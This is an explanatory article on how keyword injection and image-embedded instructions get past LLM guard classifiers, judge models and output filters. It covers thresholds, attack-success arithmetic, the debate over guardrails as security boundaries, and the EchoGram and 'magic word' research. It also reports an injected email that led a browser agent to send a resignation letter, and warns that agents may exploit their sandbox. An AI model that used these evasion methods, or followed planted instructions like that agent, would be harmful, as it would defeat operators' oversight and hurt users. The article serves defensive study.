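# Keyword and image-based bypasses of AI model guardrails

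## What a model-layer guardrail is and where it sits

AI guardrails are safety checks in and around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Companies use them to keep a model from accepting or producing prohibited material, such as instructions for building a weapon or a customer's card number. In *What are AI guardrails?*, an introductory page from IBM, Krantz and Jonker (2025) apply the term to datasets, models, applications and infrastructure, so that cleaning up training data and encrypting a server both qualify. A model-layer guardrail, in a narrower sense, is a safety check that works by interpreting content. Examples include the model's own trained refusals, the written rules a developer gives the model, and guard classifiers, which are separate models that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe before it goes any further. File permissions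 and network rules are not model-layer guardrails, because they apply regardless of what the text contains.

Any system that interprets content can misinterpret it, and researchers have documented two ways to cause this. Keyword injection adds a word or short string to a text so that a guardrail judges it differently, though the request stays the same. An image-embedded instruction reaches the model as part of a picture instead of as typed text. Both methods matter to anyone who deploys an assistant and must decide whether an active guardrail counts as a security control, as a locked account does. The answer depends largely on where each check sits and what it reads.

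### One request, start to finish

Suppose a clerk photographs a supplier's invoice, uploads it to the company's assistant, and asks it to compare the invoice with the order database and draft a reply. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points where a check can run on such a request: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The developer's written rules and the model's trained refusals take effect between those points, inside the model.

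The input check runs before the model processes the message. Microsoft trains the check's classifiers and supplies a default configuration. The company deploying the assistant can choose the severity level that triggers each filter, but it needs Microsoft's approval to turn off the filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. The check covers the text the clerk typed, but whether it also covers the photograph depends on the product.

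The system prompt comes next. It is a block of instructions that the application's developer writes and users normally do not see. The developer might use it to tell the assistant to discuss only purchasing and never to reveal one supplier's prices to another. The model receives these rules as text in the same sequence as the clerk's request, and no separate program enforces them. The model follows them only to the extent that training has taught it to give them priority.

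The model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests by fine-tuning it on approved answers and by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The trained refusal responds to everything in the model's context at once, including the system prompt, the clerk's message, the picture and any tool results. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes this "alignment" from filters that an operator can update without changing the model. The study uses "guardrail" only for the external filters, a narrower usage than the one adopted above.

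The assistant has to call a tool to look up the order, and two checks are possible at this step. One checks the action and the data that the assistant proposes to send. The other checks the tool's output, and Microsoft's specification for governing agents places it before that output re-enters the model's context. The deploying company has to configure both. In Foundry, they are preview features for agents (models that can act through tools). An agent's guardrail fully overrides the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail lacks a check, the model's guardrail does not supply it.

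The output check reads the draft reply. Some output guards wait for the complete answer, while others score it word by word as it appears. Both kinds usually supply only a signal. In the open output guard that *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes, the application chooses whether to stop the answer, replace the rest of it or send it to a human reviewer.

The reason to screen both prompts and responses is that a model may answer a risky prompt safely, which makes blocking the prompt unnecessary. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, contrasts blocking risky prompts at the source with letting borderline prompts through and checking the answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that several fine-tuned classifiers, when given only the prompt, had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49, meaning that more than half of the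 exchanges they blocked were safe.

One layer can also hide how well another works. Unit 42 sent 123 malicious prompts through three commercial platforms, and the output filters caught two, one and none of them. These low counts don't necessarily mean the filters were weak, because the model had often already refused, which left the filter with nothing to catch.

### From text to a score to a verdict

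A guard classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and those around it, then pools these vectors into a single vector *v* for the whole text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the last step as softmax(*Wv* + *b*). The weights *W* and *b*, learned from labelled examples, produce one raw score for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. For example, raw scores of 2.0 for unsafe and 0.5 for safe give an unsafe probability of about 0.82.

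A guardrail that outputs a probability of harm also needs a threshold for acting on it, and thresholds vary. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) blocks at a harm probability of 0.25 or more. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier from Meta, uses the more likely of two labels, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla text, refuses at 0.43 in its research profile, with a middle outcome of "review" for uncertain cases, and at 0.35 in a profile meant to catch more. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.40 would therefore be refused under the second profile but not refused outright under the first.

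Designers often choose a guardrail's cut-off based on the errors they can tolerate. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags text a language model rates as improbable, with the cut-off set so that it flags only about 1% of safe prompts.

An attacker can get a request past the guardrail by adding text that moves the request's score across the threshold, even if a person would still see the request as harmful. Guard developers know that classifiers can rely on surface features, and the Qwen team trained on pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording so that the classifier would not treat an ordinary verb as a sign of danger. Input length also matters because Meta's Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M has a window of 512 tokens. Its published description advises developers to split longer inputs and scan the segments in parallel.

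A guard that scores each token of an answer as it streams must combine those scores into one verdict. Flagging an answer whenever a token crosses a single threshold would trigger on isolated spikes, while requiring a long run of high scores would miss a harmful two-word answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* flags an answer if one token scores very high or if two consecutive tokens score above a lower threshold, and later scores cannot reverse the flag.

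### A language model as judge

The alternative is to give a general language model a written policy and have it judge content against that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how this differs from a conventional classifier, which never receives the policy and instead infers it from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. A judge model returns its reasoning along with its conclusion. Because it reads the policy alongside the content, a developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

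OpenAI's judge model is slower and needs more computation than a small classifier. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Internally, OpenAI uses both: small, fast classifiers select the content that the slower model then reviews. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

The two designs overlap. Qwen3Guard comes in a version that writes out its verdict and a version that scores each token. A written verdict also rests on probabilities. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), for example, obtains a verdict by comparing how likely the judge model is to produce the words "safe" and "unsafe". In both designs, the untrusted text is part of the input, so its wording can affect the result.

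Neither design settles what should count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, switching from strict to loose mode raised the largest written-verdict model's F1 score from 68.9 to 82.8 out of 100. F1 combines precision and the share of attacks caught. On the Aegis benchmark, whose labels follow a stricter policy, the same switch lowered the score from 91.4 to 76.0.

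### How a picture gets in

The clerk's photograph is processed differently. A vision-language model accepts images and text together and answers in text. In the usual design, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, and a further layer converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for text tokens. The model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence. It learns how pictures relate to text by training on images paired with captions. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how CLIP, an influential early system, learned to represent pictures and text in a shared space.

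The writing on the invoice never has to exist as characters along this route, but a text filter works only on characters. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page describes the input to Prompt Guard as a string, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes its judge models as text-only. Such a filter, placed in front of a vision-language model, checks the clerk's typed sentence but never receives the words in the photograph, so missing them is hardly a classification error. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the writing in an image into text, can supply those words, provided that it reads the picture the same way the model does.

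A check on the answer does not depend on how the request arrived. *SafeRI* (2026) tests a monitor that checks vision-language models' answers as they form, using pairs of safe and unsafe openings to the same prompt. At a threshold of 0.8, 88.5% of the openings the monitor flagged were unsafe, and it caught 92% of the unsafe ones. The prompts were typed, so the results are evidence that the monitor tracks the answer, but only indirect evidence that it works on requests made through pictures.

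### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, who tries to make the model give an answer that its safety rules forbid, sees the result, and can try again. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in content that the model reads while working for that user. For example, our clerk may be honest, but the supplier's invoice may contain instructions for the assistant.

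Vendors draw the boundary in different places. Microsoft lists "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks" as separate risks. Meta's definition of prompt injection covers untrusted data from both third parties and users, so it does not sort attacks by who makes them. The current version of Meta's Prompt Guard dropped a separate "injection" label, which Meta had found too broad to be useful, and flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. It may not flag planted text that merely asks for one more database lookup.

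Jailbreaks and injected instructions are open to different checks, so a good result against jailbreaks is weak evidence of protection against injection. A jailbreak usually has to get past the input check and tends to produce visibly forbidden text, which an output check can recognise. An injected instruction can arrive in a tool response, after the input check has run, and can lead to an action that looks routine. Qwen3Guard's categories for answers cover kinds of harmful content, and its "jailbreak" label applies only to inputs, so no label marks a harmless-looking step that the user never asked for. "Task adherence" controls, which Microsoft's setup guide recommends for some agents, are meant to catch such steps.

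### Counting failures

A false positive is a harmless input that a guardrail blocks or flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. The counts below are invented and describe one classifier at two thresholds, tested on 100 attack prompts and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 80 | 92 |
| Attacks let through (false negatives) | 20 | 8 |
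| Harmless prompts blocked (false positives) | 30 | 120 |
| Harmless prompts let through | 970 | 880 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the guard catches 80% of attacks (its recall) and blocks 3% of harmless prompts (its false positive rate). Of its 110 blocks, 80 are correct, a precision of 73%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 stops 12 more attacks but blocks 90 more harmless prompts, reducing precision to 43%. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in a test set. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the guard at 0.50 stops 800 attacks and blocks 29,970 harmless requests out of a million requests.

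In tests finished before March 10, 2025, Unit 42 compared the input filters of three platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting. The first platform's filter blocked 65 of 123 malicious prompts and 1 of 1,000 harmless ones. The second blocked 114 malicious prompts and 131 harmless ones, and the third blocked 112 and 6. The filters that blocked more malicious prompts also blocked more harmless ones, but the third caught nearly as many malicious prompts as the second with far fewer false positives.

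AUC, the area under the curve, summarizes a guardrail's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts blocked as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless prompt. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5.

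A guard can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks. On Meta's private English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks when false positives were held to 1%. Its successor had a barely higher AUC, 0.998, but caught 97.5% at the same false-positive rate.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their stated goal. It differs from the false negative rate. If 20 of 100 attacks get past the guard at 0.50 and the model refuses 15 of them, the guard's false negative rate is 20%, but the attack success rate against the whole system is 5%.

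The figure also depends on how success is judged. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, under the same threat model, with a valid judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to three small open models in languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored the substance of the answers. On one of the models, many of the answers that the first method counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

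An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). A reported rate means little without the number of attempts and the judge used to score them.

A fixed test runs a set list of attacks not tailored to the guardrail. An adaptive test lets the attacker study the guardrail and change the attack until it works. Meta lists adaptive attacks first among Prompt Guard's limitations.

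## Two views of what a guardrail is worth

The companies that build guardrails mostly accept that an attacker who keeps adapting will sometimes get through, but they still think a guardrail is worth having because it lowers risk. They judge it by the share of attacks it stops and how quickly it improves. Some government security officials and security vendors instead ask whether a guardrail sets a security boundary, a limit that holds whatever text an attacker writes. The two groups could agree that a filter stops 99% of attacks and still disagree about relying on it, because a filter that lets any attacks through is not a security boundary.

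### The builders' case

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets out the builders' reasoning at some length. The post concerns the agent in the Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this agent using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The model then revises the draft, repeating the process several times before choosing a final version. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

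OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that work. After the attacking model found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened the safeguards around it and gave all Atlas users the new model. OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers because it can read the agent's hidden reasoning, knows its own defences and has a lot of computing power. It aims to make attacks steadily harder, but thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely to be fully solved. The post is good evidence that OpenAI finds and fixes attacks, but it gives no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how many attacks still work.

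The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can repair its agent. That's a fair point about who should do the work, but it doesn't address OpenAI's claim that the work reduces successful attacks.

Microsoft's version of the argument relies more on combining defences. Microsoft (2025) counters indirect prompt injection with hardened system prompts and Spotlighting, a technique for setting untrusted text apart from instructions. A classifier called Prompt Shields scans for attacks. Other measures, including user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of smuggling data out, limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, also describes combining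 mitigations inside the model with a safety system around it in Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks*. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers according to written rules, are another example of this approach.

Several layers of guardrails can stop far more attacks than one, but the value of each extra layer depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the others, which can't be judged from the number of layers. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of the attacks that reach them. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same wording fools all three, one in ten does, the same as with a single layer.

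Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts part of the builders' case. He expects a successful new attack to work only briefly, because OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new attack patterns. He still worries that talk of layered defence creates false confidence: "If it's harder but still possible someone is going to get through."

### The officials' case

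In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known official statement of the opposing view, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. He starts with SQL injection, an older attack that most security staff already know, and thinks many of them draw the wrong lesson from it.

SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command and perhaps read the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website fixes the structure of the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database never interprets the text as an instruction. The website therefore doesn't need to recognise malicious text.

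David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and information. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will remain confusable, so designers should limit what it can do when someone confuses it.

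Extended from prompt injection to guardrails in general, the position has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach a model through one channel, and nothing in the model's design keeps them apart.
2. A check that interprets text gives a verdict that is probably right, with no guarantee.
3. The attacker chooses the text and can try again.

It follows that some harmful text will get through and that a persistent attacker has a good chance of finding it. A designer should therefore not depend on such a check to contain an attacker, but may still use one. David C himself recommends marking outside data to make injection harder, and he advises buyers to prefer vendors who explain how they reduce the risk over those who claim to stop it. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

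### Does one channel rule out a boundary?

The builders largely concede that a model can't distinguish what the user typed from outside content. In its developer guidance, Microsoft attributes indirect prompt injection partly to this inability. They reply that training can teach a model to make the distinction well enough. David C lists this kind of training among current research, along with detecting attacks and marking data, but he regards all three as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

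A human clerk also reads instructions and data through one channel, but usually knows that a demand printed on a supplier's invoice is not an order from the manager. OpenAI has something like this in mind when it says it wants users to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. A shared channel removes the guarantee that a parameterised query provides, but we can't infer from that alone how often the model will go wrong. A well-trained model might be confused once in ten attempts or once in a million.

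The premise also applies differently to different guardrails. Text sent to a judge model could in principle contain instructions to the judge. A fine-tuned guard classifier only produces a score, so an attacker can't usefully give it instructions and can only find wording that it scores wrongly. The case against relying on such a classifier must therefore depend on the other two premises.

David C's argument is about prompt injection and applies only partly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Even if a system perfectly separated instructions from data, the forbidden request would be among the instructions, and something would still have to judge its meaning. Restricting permissions, the alternative the officials prefer, is also weaker against jailbreaks, because it can stop an agent from sending a file but can't distinguish a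 harmful paragraph from a harmless one. The operator of a chatbot that only writes text may have to rely mostly on checks that interpret meaning.

### What "probably right" means

The uncertainty in the second premise has two sources. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold normally gives the same text the same verdict every time, but the operator doesn't know which texts it gets wrong. A model that generates its answer by sampling can also respond differently to the same text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that apparently identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, because of randomness in the model or changes in its context and surroundings. After a failed attempt, an attacker has to change the wording to get past a classifier but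 may only need to send the same text again to a sampling model.

A score of 99% on a fixed test is an average over attacks written in advance, and real attackers don't draw from that set. David C similarly argues that filters that block known bad phrases fall short because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. A trained classifier does better than a list of phrases because it can detect wording that wasn't in its training data, but its developers can't test every rephrasing.

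The builders can answer that companies already depend on spam filters and fraud detection, which also make mistakes, and that few people would switch them off for that reason. This argument is strongest for untargeted attacks. If criminals send 10,000 identical-looking invoices with planted instructions to 10,000 companies, a filter that stops 99% of them protects 9,900 companies. The argument is weaker when a single success does most of the possible damage. An attacker who wants one company's customer database needs to copy it only once, and 99 failed attempts beforehand don't reduce the loss.

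Fixed rules also fail when people write them badly, but those failures can be corrected with more certainty. If an administrator deletes a wrong entry from a list of permitted web addresses, the software will refuse that address every time. A developer who retrains a classifier on a missed attack can reasonably expect it to catch that attack and similar ones, but can't be as sure that it will catch the next rewording.

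### The arithmetic of trying again

Nguyen and colleagues' calculation for repeated attacks also applies to guardrails. If a guardrail stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the chance for better filters and for shorter and longer runs of attempts.

| Share of attempts stopped | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
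|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Both sides can find support in these figures. In every row, the attacker's chance of success is above zero and rises with the number of attempts, which is the officials' point. But cutting the failure rate to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. If a guardrail blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker needs 69 for an even chance of success, and if it blocks 99.9%, about 693. OpenAI's point is that guardrails make attacks take more effort, which may be enough to deter an attacker with many easier targets.

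The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts probably aren't, and they can succeed less often than it predicts. Near-copies of a failed prompt tend to fail for the same reason, and an exact copy sent to a fixed classifier will get the same result. Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose half of them succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts only about 43% of attackers have succeeded at least once, compared with 63% under the simple formula. Any variation between attackers around the same average lowers this share. In the extreme case, 1% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest never succeed, so the share stays at 1% however many times they try.

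Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from failed attempts. OpenAI's attacking model reads the record of each simulated failure and revises its next draft, which OpenAI considers close to how adaptive human attackers behave. If an attacker starts with a 1% chance and gains a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 63% to more than 99%. Attackers can also share what they learn, so others may start with an attack that has already worked.

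How much an attacker learns depends on what the attacker can observe. A jailbreaker sees the answer or refusal immediately. Someone who plants instructions in an invoice may get no reply when the attack fails, which makes the attack harder to improve. But that person can practise on a private copy of the product and send the victim only the finished version. Several of the guard models described earlier are free to download, and operators cannot count attempts against a downloaded copy.

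### Bans and rate limits

An operator can interrupt the sequence by closing an account after three blocked attempts. Each account then gives an attacker only about a 3% chance of success (1 − 0.99³), and the attacker needs 34 accounts to get back to 63%. The defence then depends on how hard accounts are to obtain. A rate limit of ten attempts a day leaves the 63% chance unchanged but spreads the attempts over ten days. If the operator notices the attack and fixes the weakness after three days, the attacker has had 30 attempts and a 26% chance of success.

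The NCSC recommends measures of this type against automated tools that probe online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. They include rate limits on accounts, access tokens and sessions, slower sign-ups for disposable email addresses, and error messages that don't help an attacker plan the next move. The advice is about services in general, not guardrails, but the same measures make each attempt on a guardrail take more effort. The article also mentions that attackers buy model access from illegal resellers. Losing an account may not matter much to those buyers.

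Bans can also hit honest users. Suppose an operator uses the hypothetical classifier from the earlier table, which blocks 3% of harmless prompts, and bans users after three blocks. An honest user who sends 100 harmless prompts then has about a 58% chance of being banned, if the errors are independent. An operator that wants to use bans needs a filter that blocks far fewer harmless prompts, or a person to review each case.

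An account ban can hit the wrong person in an indirect injection, because the planted text arrives through an honest employee's account. The attacker may have no account to close. Monitoring is more promising. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an injection, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they might expose an attack in its early stages. Those retries can defeat a filter used alone, but they can also expose the attacker if somebody reads the logs.

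### Official advice since December 2025

Later official guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends guardrails but advises against relying on any single security mechanism. They recommend prompt injection filters and say strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also recommend layering several kinds of guardrail, including specialised machine-learning filters, and use the term broadly enough to cover fixed deny lists. They suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests limited confidence in the filters.

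The NCSC followed with interim advice on autonomous agents after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC treats the safeguards built into models as a baseline that attackers may bypass. Where an organisation could not accept the consequences of a failure, the NCSC suggests adding safeguards such as classifiers, deterministic provers and wider technical controls. It also warns that an agent may find and exploit a weakness in the sandbox meant to confine it, so ordinary software controls can fail too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice dates from 20 August, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

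The NCSC warns against relying on AI safeguards, but it has also worked on improving them. According to Professional Security, it and the UK's AI Security Institute proposed principles for programmes that reward people for reporting ways around these safeguards. Such programmes make sense only if developers can make good use of the reports. The NCSC and OpenAI are fairly close on this point, and officials and developers disagree less than their headlines suggest.

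### Kiteworks' stronger claim

Kiteworks, a company that sells software for controlling access to sensitive data, goes further than any of the agencies. Its sales brief *Six AI Vulnerabilities. Three Gaps. One Architectural Answer* (2026) describes guardrails as "configuration settings inside the system being attacked", which can supplement real controls but never replace them. The "architectural answer" is Kiteworks' product, which checks each request from an AI agent against an access policy before the agent receives any data. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

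The word "configuration" adds little to the argument. Firewall rules and file permissions are also configuration settings, and security staff rightly count both as controls. They differ from guardrails because software can enforce them without interpreting the attacker's prose. Some guardrails, such as guard classifiers, are separate programs from the model under attack, but they still have to interpret the attacker's text. That is the real weakness, and David C identifies it more accurately.

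Kiteworks supports its claim with six vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed between mid-2025 and April 2026, and asserts that model-level guardrails failed in all of them. Its own table only partly supports this. Kiteworks attributes one case, in which a compromised plugin harvested login credentials, to excessive access and poor containment. In another, which affected Salesforce's agents, the attacker paid five dollars for an expired web domain that was still on a list of permitted addresses. That list, a control outside the model, failed because nobody had kept it up to date. GrafanaGhost fits the claim best because, by Kiteworks' account, a single keyword defeated the guardrail.

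Freestone (2026), Kiteworks' chief strategy officer, repeats the claim in an opinion article, *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*. He denies that system prompts, safety filters or human review are security controls "in any meaningful sense". Much of his evidence is old. He cites jailbreak research from 2023 and a 2024 benchmark in which indirect injection worked against GPT-4 24% of the time, or 47% with a strengthened attack. These results show that models were easy to manipulate then, but not how much later training has helped. His evidence against human review is a Kiteworks survey of 225 organisations, in which 41% to 44% lacked basic controls of that kind, but such controls may still work for the organisations that have adopted them.

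Freestone's argument about audits is stronger. An instruction not to open a file doesn't prove that the model never opened it, while a log of refused requests at least records what the access system did. But access control that limits which data an agent may read would not have stopped the Atlas agent from sending the resignation letter, because the agent used an ability to send email that it needed for legitimate work.

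Burt, Maietta and Posniewski make a milder criticism in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They work at Luminos.AI and write for lawyers and compliance staff. They consider guardrails useful for catching obvious problems but poor at catching legal risks that depend on context, such as plausible but wrong medical advice. Their description is based largely on word filters and fits a judge model with a detailed policy less well. But the questions they want companies to ask apply to any guardrail: which risks it doesn't cover, what evidence shows that it works reliably, and what happens when it fails.

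### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about whether a company should accept a small chance of a large loss, which no experiment will settle. The rest depends on facts. The builders' case is much weaker if a few added characters can reliably reverse a classifier's decision, and stronger if retraining removes the weakness without creating another. GrafanaGhost is relevant only if the keyword caused the breach and other defences had not already failed.

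Images also raise the questions of whether a model that learned to refuse typed requests refuses the same requests when they appear in a picture, and whether an attacker can make a picture that a person, a filter and a model each interpret differently.

Two further questions are how well guardrails with good test scores work against an attacker who studies them, and how many harmless requests a stricter filter blocks to achieve those scores. A company that buys a guardrail then has to find out how well its own system is protected when the setting is enabled. The officials' advice also assumes that controls outside the model can contain an attack while leaving the assistant able to do its job, and that assumption needs checking.

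## Short strings that change a classifier's verdict

A short addition to a prompt can make a guard classifier pass a request it would otherwise block, even if the addition means nothing to a person. The request is still harmful because the protected model often ignores the extra text and answers the rest. Researchers have traced these failures to three causes: training data that associates some strings with one label, text embeddings that cluster around a shared direction, and tokenizers that split up slightly altered words. These causes need different fixes, some easier than others.

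### Strings that training ties to one label

Developers often build a guard's training set from public datasets and give each dataset a single label, such as harmless for ordinary conversations and malicious for collections of jailbreaks. But the datasets also differ in topic, formatting and vocabulary. If a string is common in the conversations and rare in the attacks, the classifier can reduce its training error by treating the string as a sign of safety.

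Suppose a string appears in 50 of 10,000 harmless examples and in 1 of 10,000 malicious ones. A simple classifier that treats each string as independent evidence divides the odds of harm by 50 whenever the string appears. A request with an unsafe probability of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. Adding the string cuts the odds to 0.38 to 1, a probability of about 0.28, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 lets the request through. If the string were equally common in both sets, it would leave the score unchanged. Neural classifiers weigh words in context and don't simply multiply odds, but unbalanced data biases them in the same direction.

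*EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025) uses this imbalance to find strings that reverse guards' verdicts. Schulz and Yeung work at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and they reversed verdicts from an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier, an unnamed commercial prompt-injection classifier, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. Single strings changed only some of Qwen3Guard's verdicts, but combinations changed more, and the same combinations also affected the 4-billion-parameter version. Schulz and Yeung suspect the cause is a flaw in the training rather than a limit of small models.

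Schulz and Yeung give individual examples but no flip rate over a whole test set, so their evidence shows that these guards can fail this way, but not how often they do. They also claim that the weakness extends to the guardrails that protect GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but they didn't test the guards that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google run. They showed only that GPT-4o still followed one altered prompt.

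The Qwen team's training pairs, described earlier, should weaken the link between ordinary words and labels, but they evidently didn't remove every such link. Many of the EchoGram strings are nonsense, and a developer is unlikely to write a matched pair of requests around a meaningless fragment. Even a small embedding model can have a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens, which can be combined into far more strings.

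Independent researchers have found the same dependence on surface features. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed those words and tested the prompts again. Protect AI's second detector rejected 53.9% of the prompts with the words and 23.8% without them, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 rejected 11.5% and 1.7%. Deepset's detector rejected most of the prompts either way (87.6% and 86.7%). Because the prompts otherwise stayed the same, the drop for Protect AI's detector is good evidence that particular words determine many of its verdicts.

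*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that developers fine-tune to resist attacks. If most training examples with a given word are attacks, the model can easily reduce its training error by detecting the word, without learning what makes an attack harmful. It then refuses harmless text that contains the word and complies with attacks that avoid it.

Guards may also learn the general style of published attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guards on public test prompts and on 145 new ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Many of the new prompts disguised requests as business or research tasks, which may have made them harder for any guard. The difference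 between the two guards still suggests that the size of the drop depends on how a developer trains the guard.

### Embeddings that crowd around one direction

Some guards combine an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, with a small classifier trained on those vectors. If the embedding model scales every vector to length one, the vectors all lie on a sphere. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a similarity typically within about 0.04 of zero.

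Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* that real embeddings are much closer together. The average similarity between encyclopedia texts was 0.71 on sentence-t5-base, a small embedding model, and ranged from 0.36 to 0.81 on four other models. The embeddings of texts on every subject therefore share a large component, and a classifier has to distinguish them by what remains.

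Some of the tokens that Liang and colleagues call "magic words" push almost any text further towards the shared direction, and others pull a text away from its own paraphrases. Either kind can move a harmful text to a region where the classifier saw few training examples and its verdict is unreliable. Liang and colleagues suggest that some of these tokens are so rare that training barely changed their random starting values, and a few happened to start out pointing in a direction that has these effects.

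To test the effect on guards, the researchers trained three classifiers on sentence-t5-base embeddings: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with two hidden layers. The classifiers screened both prompts and answers, and were trained on data from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests. Adding a magic word lowered the AUC of all three close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. The choice of classifier made little difference, which suggests that the embeddings caused the problem.

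The main repair needs no retraining of the embedding model:

e′ = (e − m) / |e − m|

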